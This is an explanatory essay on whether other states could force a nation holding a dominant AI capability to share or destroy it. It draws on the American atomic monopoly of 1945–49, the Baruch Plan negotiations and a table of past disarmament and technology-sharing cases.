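# Could one nation be forced to share or destroy a dominant AI capability, and how long would it take?

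## What sharing or destroying an AI capability would mean

A dominant AI capability is a set of AI systems so far ahead of everyone else's that their owner could impose its will on other states. The idea became prominent in American policy debate in 2024. In an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz traces its rise to two texts published that year, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and one by Dario Amodei, who runs the competing AI company Anthropic. Both men wanted the United States, alone or with allied democracies, to secure a commanding lead. A congressional commission on China later recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A country nearing such a lead would alarm others, which might demand that it share or destroy the technology.

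Suppose one state, the leader, has the most advanced AI on its territory, held by its companies or its government. Its systems design weapons, break into computer networks and carry out AI research better than any person or machine elsewhere. Other states are perhaps a year behind and falling further back. Their governments conclude that the leader will soon be able to disarm them or dictate to them, and they demand that it share or destroy the capability. Could they make it comply before its lead made it too strong to coerce?

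### Decisive advantage and compellence

The danger these governments fear is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other means large enough for "complete world domination". That is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet in his view it failed in all three wars. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. The island is weaker evidence, since no industrial state has had much to gain by subduing it.

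The wars do suggest a wide range of intermediate positions in which a leader could win a conflict with heavy losses, or negotiate from great strength, but could not dictate terms. Other states can still hurt a leader in that position, so they can still bargain with it. But they may not know whether the leader is in that position or is about to become too strong for them to hurt, and they would have to act on their fears.

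Forcing a state to give something up is called compellence, a term the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s as a counterpart to deterrence. A deterrent threat is meant to keep a state from acting, so whoever makes it can wait, and if nothing happens, the threat has worked or was never necessary. A compellent threat is meant to make a state do something or undo what it has already done. It needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can delay indefinitely, and it must specify what would count as enough. The target also has to back down visibly. For these reasons, scholars usually consider compellence harder than deterrence.

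With AI, deterrence is easy to confuse with compellence because outsiders may not know whether a training run has begun. A threat against a run is deterrence before the leader starts it and compellence afterward.

### What an AI capability consists of

An AI capability has four main parts, whereas a bomb is a single object. Only one of the four is like a bomb in that whoever hands it over or takes it apart no longer has it.

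Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in an ordinary computer file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A state that shares its weights still has them, and the recipient can pass them on to anyone. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place. Deleting the file is quick, but proving that no other copy exists is harder. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal.

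Compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, is the part of an AI capability most like the machinery of a nuclear programme. Large data centres use a lot of power and stay in one place, so other states can find and destroy them. Handing over chips also leaves the giver with fewer. But chips are easier to move than data centres. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of running estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A developer can also rent compute in another country without moving any chips.

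A team needs research knowledge to build the next model, including which training methods work and which experiments wasted money. Bombing a data centre would not erase this knowledge, and Chinese developers already get a good deal of it from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a developer gains by following close behind another. Some of the gain comes from theft, and some from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Much of it comes from waiting, since training data that is very expensive today sells for far less a few months later.

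The last part of an AI capability is its staff. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers while the United States attracts the most talented, which suggests that these researchers move readily between countries. A government can order its researchers to stop work or to teach foreigners, but it cannot copy them or delete what they know. Most of the leading researchers work for private companies, and Segal writes that insight into what the newest models can do is also mainly held there. If the American government agreed to surrender the country's AI capability, it would first have to obtain it from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

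A state can therefore lose one part and keep most of the capability, or receive one part and gain little. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. If both sides had identical weights, the Americans could in principle still run many times more copies at once and start work on a successor immediately. IFP also estimates that this compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. The evidence for these figures is thin, as ChinaTalk concedes about the distillation estimate, but they make it doubtful that a single transfer of weights would keep two countries level for long.

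### The demands, from mildest to harshest

Other states could ask for quite different things under the heading of "share or destroy". Ranked by how much the leader would give up, the main demands are these:

1. A freeze. The leader stops training more capable systems and keeps everything it has.
2. Access to the system. Foreign governments or companies use the leader's AI over a network, while it runs on the leader's machines.
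3. A copy of the weights. Other states run the system on their own chips, under their own rules.
4. A jointly run project. The leader places its compute, staff and research under a body in which other states have a say, and so gives up sole control of the next system as well as the present one.
5. Destruction. The leader deletes the weights and, in the severest version, dismantles the data centres and bans the research.

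The parties to a freeze would have to agree on what stops. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research inside the company continues, according to UA.News, so a rival government might well regard this as no freeze at all. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also asked Congress to bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. This narrower freeze would target the stage where AI begins to speed up AI research. The first example is a company's voluntary decision and the second is a proposed domestic law, so they provide little evidence about whether a foreign power could impose either kind of freeze.

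Giving other states access leaves the leader in control, because it can watch what they do and cut them off. Segal raises the possibility that the companies themselves could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or regulation. Handing over the weights is the first step on the list that the leader cannot reverse. Each state that demanded them must then worry about the others, and about any group that obtains a copy from the least careful among them.

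The ranking therefore does not measure how safe the rest of the world would be afterwards. The leader would lose the most if it had to destroy the system, yet its researchers would remember how they built it and could probably rebuild it sooner than anyone else could build it for the first time. A freeze would take the least from the leader and would preserve the lead that caused the alarm, but it might still be the most useful first demand, for reasons of time.

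### Time needed and time available

The time available runs from the moment when others can see a dangerous lead to the moment when nobody can coerce the leader any longer. The time needed is what it takes to detect the lead, decide on a response, apply pressure, carry out the handover and check it. Coercion can succeed only if

*detection + decision + pressure + handover + checking < time available*

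where some steps may overlap and so shorten the total. This is a necessary condition. A leader might have ample time to comply and still refuse.

The window for action opens when the evidence becomes available, so every week in which foreign intelligence services miss it or argue about it is lost. Companies can delay the opening by keeping their best models in-house. The window closes once the leader is safe from anything its rivals can do to it, which may happen well before it has a decisive strategic advantage over them. Checking for hidden copies also has to happen within the window, because rivals can do nothing about copies they discover later.

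Pressure can also change how much time is available. A freeze that holds stops the lead from growing while the parties negotiate the remaining terms, which is the reason to demand one first. A threat without a freeze could make the leader hurry. Whether the parties would have years or only weeks depends above all on how fast a lead in AI can grow.

### The position in December 2026

The United States holds by far the largest share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Segal, who measures the performance of chip clusters instead, gives 75% and 15% for May 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, though some of it may be outside the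 United States. China's chip industry is not close to filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's total compute. The United States also depends on Taiwan, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres.

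The difference in results is much smaller than the difference in chips. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures reported by ChinaTalk. Those figures use public release dates, and ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap because American companies often hold back their strongest models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so the rest of the world already receives something like the third demand on the list, more than half a year late. The gap was narrower in March 2026 on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, where The Next Web (2026) reported scores of 1,503 for the top American model and 1,464 for the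 top Chinese one. Preferences among chat answers are a poor guide to military or scientific power, so the estimates in months deserve more weight here.

No state is known to hold a decisive strategic advantage today. A lead of seven to nine months is valuable, but there is no public evidence that it would let the United States disarm China, which has nuclear weapons, or dictate to it. A secret system could in theory change this assessment, but only if it were very far ahead of anything AI companies have released.

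Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down AI development. When Amodei called in September 2026 for a global slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to China, President Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Later that month the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which differ mainly in that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the talks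 to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before their talks, Trump told the assembled Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). But the two agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that involves AI. Bessent announced this the next day and added that American labs needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

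Beijing has come closer to asking for a share. Xi said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), and in September China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. These are general arguments for openness. Neither amounts to compellence, because neither sets a deadline, names a system that the United States should hand over or threatens a penalty for keeping it.

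## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly is the closest precedent for a demand that one state share or destroy a dominant technology. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. It remained the only country with such weapons until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its scientists had built with some help from spies. In those four years, American officials offered to hand the bomb to an international body, and the Soviet government called for its destruction. Some Western generals and intellectuals wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten it, before it had a bomb.

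### The American offer

Scientists raised the idea of giving up sole control before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate international control. Roosevelt came away mainly suspecting that Bohr might be a security risk, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI and other new technologies. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior administrators of American wartime science, made a more practical case for an agreement. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, after which only an international agreement could keep the United States safe, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

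In November 1945 Bush drew up a three-stage plan. Countries would first exchange basic science. They would then admit United Nations inspectors and gradually share practical know-how, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb didn't help him in talks with Moscow. In December Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission made up of Canada and the eleven members of the Security Council.

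A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, then produced a much more detailed proposal. Their scientific consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought a ban backed by inspectors would be too weak, because a country that ran its own nuclear plants for peaceful purposes could use some of them to make bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and operate every dangerous plant. It would spread those plants among several countries so that no single state would have them all if the scheme collapsed.

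The Authority would check compliance partly by inspection but mainly by being the only body allowed to do dangerous work. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation at the United Nations, writes in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the United States would hand over its assets in a fixed order: know-how first, then plants, then fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that go into a bomb), and finally the military laboratories and finished weapons. He thought the transfer could have taken years. Even the know-how would come in stages. Under the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the United States would begin by disclosing only what other delegations needed to judge whether the proposals could work.

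The Soviet Union had no bombs to surrender, but it would have had to open its territory early. The Authority would first take an inventory of the world's uranium, so foreign staff would enter the Soviet Union long before the United States gave up any weapons. Meanwhile, American factories could keep making bombs, and the report set no date for them to stop.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's choice to represent the United States, presented an amended version to the Commission on 14 June 1946. His version left more of the mining and refining to private industry. It also called for swift punishment of violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto as they could any other Council action. In the speech, which Atomic Archive prints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he offered that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those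 it had and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy. All three steps would follow only after the control system was operating effectively.

Baruch also set a condition that no treaty on atomic energy could have met. He told the delegates that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it needed a guarantee of safety against other weapons too, and even "against war itself".

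### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violations, which each government would enforce at home.

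Gromyko proposed two committees under the Security Council, both subject to the veto. One would organise the exchange of scientific information, and the other would see that states kept the agreement. But he wanted to discuss how to check compliance only after the ban was in force, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the American energy department's technical information office. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a New Zealand press report of the time, records that at the end of July he told the Commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He said that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the real safeguard was cooperation among nations.

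Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reports that he warned in June that the secret could not remain one country's property indefinitely, and that many countries would eventually possess it. This argument was better than the plan, and it was close to what Bush and Conant had told their own government nearly two years before.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

Each side wanted the other to give up its main protection first. The United States was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to hold back the much larger Soviet forces in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy, because the United States could not easily bomb mines, laboratories and factories without knowing where they were. A uranium survey would have revealed some of those locations.

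Baruch's sequence of steps put the Soviet Union's greatest risk at the start. If the process broke down after the survey, the United States would have both its bombs and a better list of targets. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained inside the administration that the Soviet Union had only "two cards": American ignorance of its research and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Washington, he objected, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a hidden American veto, since the United States would lose little by abandoning the process partway through.

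Gromyko's sequence put the danger on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether a Soviet programme was under way and with no agreed means of finding out. It could have built more bombs, because its engineers would still have known how, but the Soviet army would have had an advantage in Europe in the meantime.

The two sides would have had trouble dividing their concessions into smaller, equal steps to be taken in turn. Revealing a factory's location to a foreign government cannot be undone, and the last few bombs in a small stockpile may deter nearly as well as the whole. The Commission also had to decide who would certify that one stage was complete and the next could begin. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the American terms left this to the Commission, where the Soviet Union could normally count on one other vote, Poland's.

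Inspection posed a problem beyond the dispute over stages, and more trust in the timetable would not have solved it. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue that inspection intrusive enough to reassure one side can expose the other to attack. They find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as an existential threat.

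Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the Security Council veto over punishing violations, which mattered less. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the remedy would be war or the threat of it, and a veto could not prevent other states from fighting. Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was vital that he had little room to compromise.

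### The vote and the deadlock

The Soviet position moved somewhat in the autumn of 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's papers in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved this on 9 November.

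Baruch forced a vote anyway, and on 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The large majority made little difference because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

In June 1947 Gromyko proposed a fuller scheme, in which an international commission's own inspectors would periodically visit mines and atomic plants and investigate suspected violations. This went further than today's Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspections do not generally cover uranium mines. Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in France the next day that the chance of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But Gromyko still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before states concluded the agreement on inspection.

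The majority rejected the scheme by nine votes to two in April 1948. Goldschmidt helped write the reasons for the rejection and later wondered whether he had helped destroy a unique opportunity, since Moscow never again offered to open its territory as much. Even so, he doubted that diplomats could have completed a convention before the first Soviet test. In May 1948 the Commission reported an impasse after more than 200 meetings. The General Assembly wanted the talks to continue, and according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the American Congress, they were not suspended until November 1949, about three months after the monopoly ended.

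The order of steps alone would probably have prevented an agreement even if both governments had wanted one, but it is much less clear that they did. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A recollection so long after the event is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what the Soviet programme was doing. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

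### Why nobody could compel the United States

The Soviet Union never made a full compellent threat. Gromyko named the weapons the United States should destroy and set a deadline, but the deadline would start to run only once Washington had accepted the convention. He threatened no penalty for refusing it.

His government could hurt American interests. After demobilisation the Soviet army still had 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in western Europe, not counting Britain. American planners expected a war to leave Europe and parts of Asia under Soviet occupation for at least a year. This serious threat helped to deter an American attack. But it did not help to make the United States give up the bomb, and may have hurt, because American officials' own main reason for keeping the bomb was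 the weakness of Western armies. Greater fear of the Soviet Union in western Europe therefore made the monopoly more valuable.

The Soviet Union could do little to the United States itself. It had no atomic weapons and no fleet of long-range bombers to carry them. The American economy did not depend on Soviet trade, and during the war the Soviet Union had received American aid, which Truman then cancelled. Stalin also could not assemble a coalition, because most governments on the UN Atomic Energy Commission leaned towards the American plan. The United States therefore led the diplomatic majority as well as the technology. The states that formally renounced atomic weapons in 1947 were Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania, which had been on the losing side of the war and had to accept the clause in their peace treaties.

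The United States gained little obedience from being the only country with the bomb. Byrnes found it of no help in negotiations, and Wu judges that it was too destructive for Washington to use to stop governments from changing sides after the war. The bomb therefore fell short of a dominant capability. Goldschmidt puts the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in the middle of 1946. That was enough to destroy cities but not to defeat the Soviet Union, which had time to respond.

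### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet programme started with a good deal of information from the American one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed on details of its work. The United States itself published more in August 1945 in the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. The first edition mentioned an unexpected fault in the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, removed the mention from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the cut.

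Groves had supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and mark out what could safely be made public. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets because he considered their industry too primitive and their uranium too poor. Many officials shared his view. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Goldschmidt recalls that most scientific experts had forecast three to six years, and that governments either disbelieved the forecast or forgot it.

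Besides information, the Soviet Union needed to find uranium, build reactors and factories, and train people to run them. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the Manhattan Project. The first Soviet reactor first sustained a chain reaction less than a week before the United Nations voted on the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years after the reactor started, about as long as the Americans had taken, and four years after ordering a crash programme.

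The United States had four years in which the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, and American officials believed they had longer. They therefore saw less reason to make concessions than they would have if they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. The Soviet government had an incentive to wait, because its position was improving each year, and it could offer proposals and refuse inspectors in the meantime.

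### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain had the strongest claim to share in the bomb. It had started the first organised atomic weapons programme, then transferred its expertise to the Manhattan Project and joined as a junior partner. In July 1946 Congress nevertheless passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which cut off the exchange of weapons information even with allies.

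Congress argued mainly about whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Many Americans believed there was a single "atomic secret" that would let anyone who knew it build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining, with little success, that the basic physics was already public and that the hard parts were industrial capacity and experience.

Although the law kept information from Britain, the British government secretly decided in January 1947 to produce its own weapons, and it tested one in October 1952. In Goldschmidt's view, the law also encouraged other countries to start independent programmes, the reverse of what Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted.

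Congress relaxed the law in July 1958, allowing the government to share weapons designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. In practice this meant Britain, which by then had both atomic and hydrogen bombs. Refusing to share no longer kept Britain from having these weapons, and it made the two allies pay separately for much of the same research. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington more willing to pool its efforts. Britain regained access to the information after twelve years, when it needed it least. This history gives a middle power little reason to expect an AI leader to share out of friendship or gratitude, though it is only one case and the law owed a lot to a domestic quarrel.

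### The argument for striking first

While the monopoly lasted, some people argued for using it to stop any rival from ending it. The American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force. In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. This would have been compellence in the other direction, with the leader making the demand of the follower.

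The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, also called for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war. One listener remembered him going further in a speech and calling for an attack before the Soviets had the bomb. In this account, Russell argued that war between the two powers was bound to come sooner or later, and that once both had atomic weapons it would be far more destructive than either world war. He saw an early American attack as the only way to prevent that worse catastrophe, according to the listener.

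Russell's argument depends on the premise that a later war was certain. If it was, an earlier and smaller war might have saved lives. But nobody could know that, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought the atomic war he expected. If the United States had acted on his conclusion, it would have killed a very large number of people to avoid a war that did not happen. That was not obvious in 1948, and the good outcome does not show that the risk was small.

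Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Washington held back from attacking the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles, and many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union at much lower cost. Even a limited strike on atomic plants would probably have grown into a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe put likely Soviet deaths in the millions, allied deaths in the hundreds of thousands or more, and American military deaths in the tens of thousands. They describe these figures as crude and have no clear source for them.

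The attack might also have failed. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic facilities were scattered, and American planners had poor intelligence on where they were. The Soviet government relied on secrecy to make these facilities hard to target, and Baruch's inspectors would have ended that secrecy.

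American complacency also reduced the pressure to attack. Officials who expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s had no reason to risk a war in 1948, and many of them opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. Public support for preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and such a war had lost much of its purpose. Outsiders watching an AI leader could make the same mistake, misjudging how fast it is moving and becoming alarmed only after their best opportunity to act has passed.

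### How far the case carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that these years are only a single case, and they had much better records for the American side than for the Soviet one. They also list differences between AI and the atomic bomb. Some of these would make it easier for others to compel a leading nation, and some would make it harder.

Handing over the bomb in 1946 would have been simpler than handing over advanced AI today. The American government owned the bombs and the factories, whereas companies own most of today's advanced AI. The United States also had so few bombs that, as Goldschmidt observes, it could not have hidden a significant number of them. A copy of a model's weights is far easier to hide. Giving up the bombs would also have done little harm to the civilian economy, whereas businesses around the world already use AI, and a ban or a foreign owner would disrupt many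 of them.

Political agreement may be easier now than it was in the 1940s, when the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do today. But people then had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and fear of the bomb led some who would normally have dismissed international control to consider it. The risks of AI are more disputed, and governments may have to decide on controls before any comparable disaster has occurred.

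The most important difference between the bomb and AI is that waiting may be more dangerous for a state that is behind in AI. The Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan and try to catch up because it did not need to match the United States bomb for bomb. Once a country can strike back after being attacked, further weapons add much less to its security. The United States had more than 100 bombs in 1949, yet a single Soviet test ended the monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage. If there is none, a country that spent four years reaching the leader's present level could still be as exposed as when it started.

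## States that gave up weapons or technology under pressure

Nobody could force the United States to give up the atomic bomb, but outside pressure has disarmed weaker states and sometimes made the owners of a valuable technology share it. The table lists eight cases of disarmament and three of sharing. "Demand to agreement" is the time from a clear demand, or the event that prompted one, to the target's acceptance. "Agreement to result" is the time from that acceptance until outsiders could confirm that the weapons were gone, or until the recipient could use the technology.

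| Case | Who pressed whom | What they demanded | Demand to agreement | Agreement to result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | The Allies, a defeated state | A small army without aircraft, tanks or submarines | 7 weeks | About 7½ years | Hidden arms, trained officers, heavy industry |
| Iraq from 1991 | The UN Security Council, a defeated state | An end to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and longer-range missiles | 3 days | Unconfirmed when inspectors left after more than 7 years | No stockpiles, but no proof of that |
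| South Africa, 1990–93 | Mainly its own decision | Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No clear demand with a deadline | About 3½ years from the order to dismantle | Enriched uranium under inspection |
| Ukraine, 1991–96 | The United States and Russia, a new state | Transfer of all warheads to Russia | 2 years | About 2½ years | Missile industry and nuclear power plants |
| Libya, 2003 | The United States and Britain, an isolated state | An end to its unconventional weapons | 9 months of talks | 6 weeks for sensitive nuclear parts, over 12 years for the last chemicals | Some undeclared chemical weapons |
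| Syria, 2013–14 | The United States, with Russia as go-between | Surrender of chemical weapons | 3½ weeks after a gas attack | 9 months to ship out the declared chemicals | Chlorine and probably a hidden stock |
| Iran, 2013–16 | Six powers, a state under sanctions | Limits on uranium enrichment | 20 months from an interim deal, 9 years from the first UN demand | 6 months | A smaller programme and its experts |
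| North Korea from 1993 | The United States and its allies | An end to its nuclear programme | 19 months to a freeze | Never | A nuclear arsenal |
| Haber-Bosch process, 1919 | France, a German company | The method for making ammonia | 4½ months | About 7½ years | The company's plants and secrets |
| Flu samples, 2007–11 | Indonesia, the World Health Organization and vaccine-producing states | A share of the benefits from its virus samples | Just over 4 years | No flu pandemic since to test it | The companies' patents |
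| COVID-19 patents, 2020–22 | India and South Africa, vaccine-producing states | Suspension of intellectual property rights | 20 months | No known use | Trade secrets and most patents |

The three fastest agreements followed a military defeat or the threat of an imminent attack. In the other cases, the target had time to bargain, and the talks took months or years. Disarmament could still be slow after a quick agreement, as it was in Germany and Iraq.

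### Germany and Iraq after defeat

The Allies handed Germany their draft peace terms in May 1919, and its delegates signed the Treaty of Versailles seven weeks later. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a United Nations study of arms limits imposed on defeated states, explains that the Allies wanted such limits because the war had ended in 1918 before they had destroyed Germany's forces, and occupying the country would have meant heavy losses. Victors usually have no need of arms limits, because they destroy the loser's forces during the war or occupy its whole territory afterwards. Tanner also argues that disarming Germany was not an Allied war aim and owed a good deal to electoral politics in Britain.

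The Treaty of Versailles set countable limits on Germany's military wherever possible. It capped the army at 100,000 men, and a table fixed how many weapons the army could have (US State Department, *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)*). Allied inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and Germany paid for them. Even so, the British War Office (1920) expected the army to reach the permitted size only on 1 January 1921, almost a year after the treaty took effect.

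The notes to the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* record that Germans who held war material were uncooperative from the outset. The aircraft commission finished in March 1922, although a smaller committee continued monitoring until 1926. The naval commission closed in September 1924. The military commission, which had to look for rifles and machine guns as well as fortresses, stayed until January 1927.

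By then the Allies had decided to accept less than the treaty required. Marshal Ferdinand Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *International*, a magazine story, called this untrue but said Germany had disarmed enough to keep France safe. In a 1928 parliamentary answer, recorded in Hansard's *Peace Treaties (Disarmament)*, the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, described the results as "on the whole satisfactory and adequate". The commission's report stayed secret until a Belgian senator had parts of it published in 1933. According to *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper account of those parts, the report listed hidden arms, militarised police and new fortifications, and found that the army was training for war.

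Outside pressure was nearly the only reason Germany accepted the arms limits, since few Germans wanted them, and the limits lasted only while the Allies were willing to enforce them. Adolf Hitler openly rejected them in 1935, eight years after the inspectors had left. Tanner thinks all such arrangements share this weakness because they are one-sided and often punitive, which keeps them from becoming lasting agreements. Enforcement also divided the Allies.

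The Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, just after Iraq lost the Gulf War, and Iraq accepted the terms three days later. Here too, the victors had stopped short of occupation. According to Tanner, occupying the whole country would have exceeded the United Nations mandate and troubled other Arab states, and the White House worried more about Iraq breaking apart than about it rearming. The resolution required Iraq to declare its unconventional weapons within fifteen days and give them up under inspection. An oil embargo would stay in place until it did.

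Iraq declared some of its weapons and, in the summer of 1991, secretly destroyed much of the rest, with no inspectors present and without adequate records. For the next seven years it could not account for the missing weapons, and inspectors, who repeatedly caught it lying, had no reason to believe the weapons were gone. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. The United States invaded in 2003, partly on the grounds that Iraq still had such weapons. American investigators then established that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

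Iraq disarmed quite fast and got almost no credit for it. This was partly the fault of its ruler, Saddam Hussein, who wanted Iran to keep fearing him. But American officials had also said that sanctions should stay as long as he was in power, which gave him little reason to be candid. A country that led in AI and deleted its model weights without witnesses would be in much the same position as Iraq in 1991, with even less wreckage to show.

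### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons by itself and then given them all up. President F. W. de Klerk ordered its six finished bombs dismantled in February 1990, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, when the work was nearly done. He told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, reviewed years of operating records from the enrichment plant and reported that September that it had found no sign that South Africa was withholding nuclear material.

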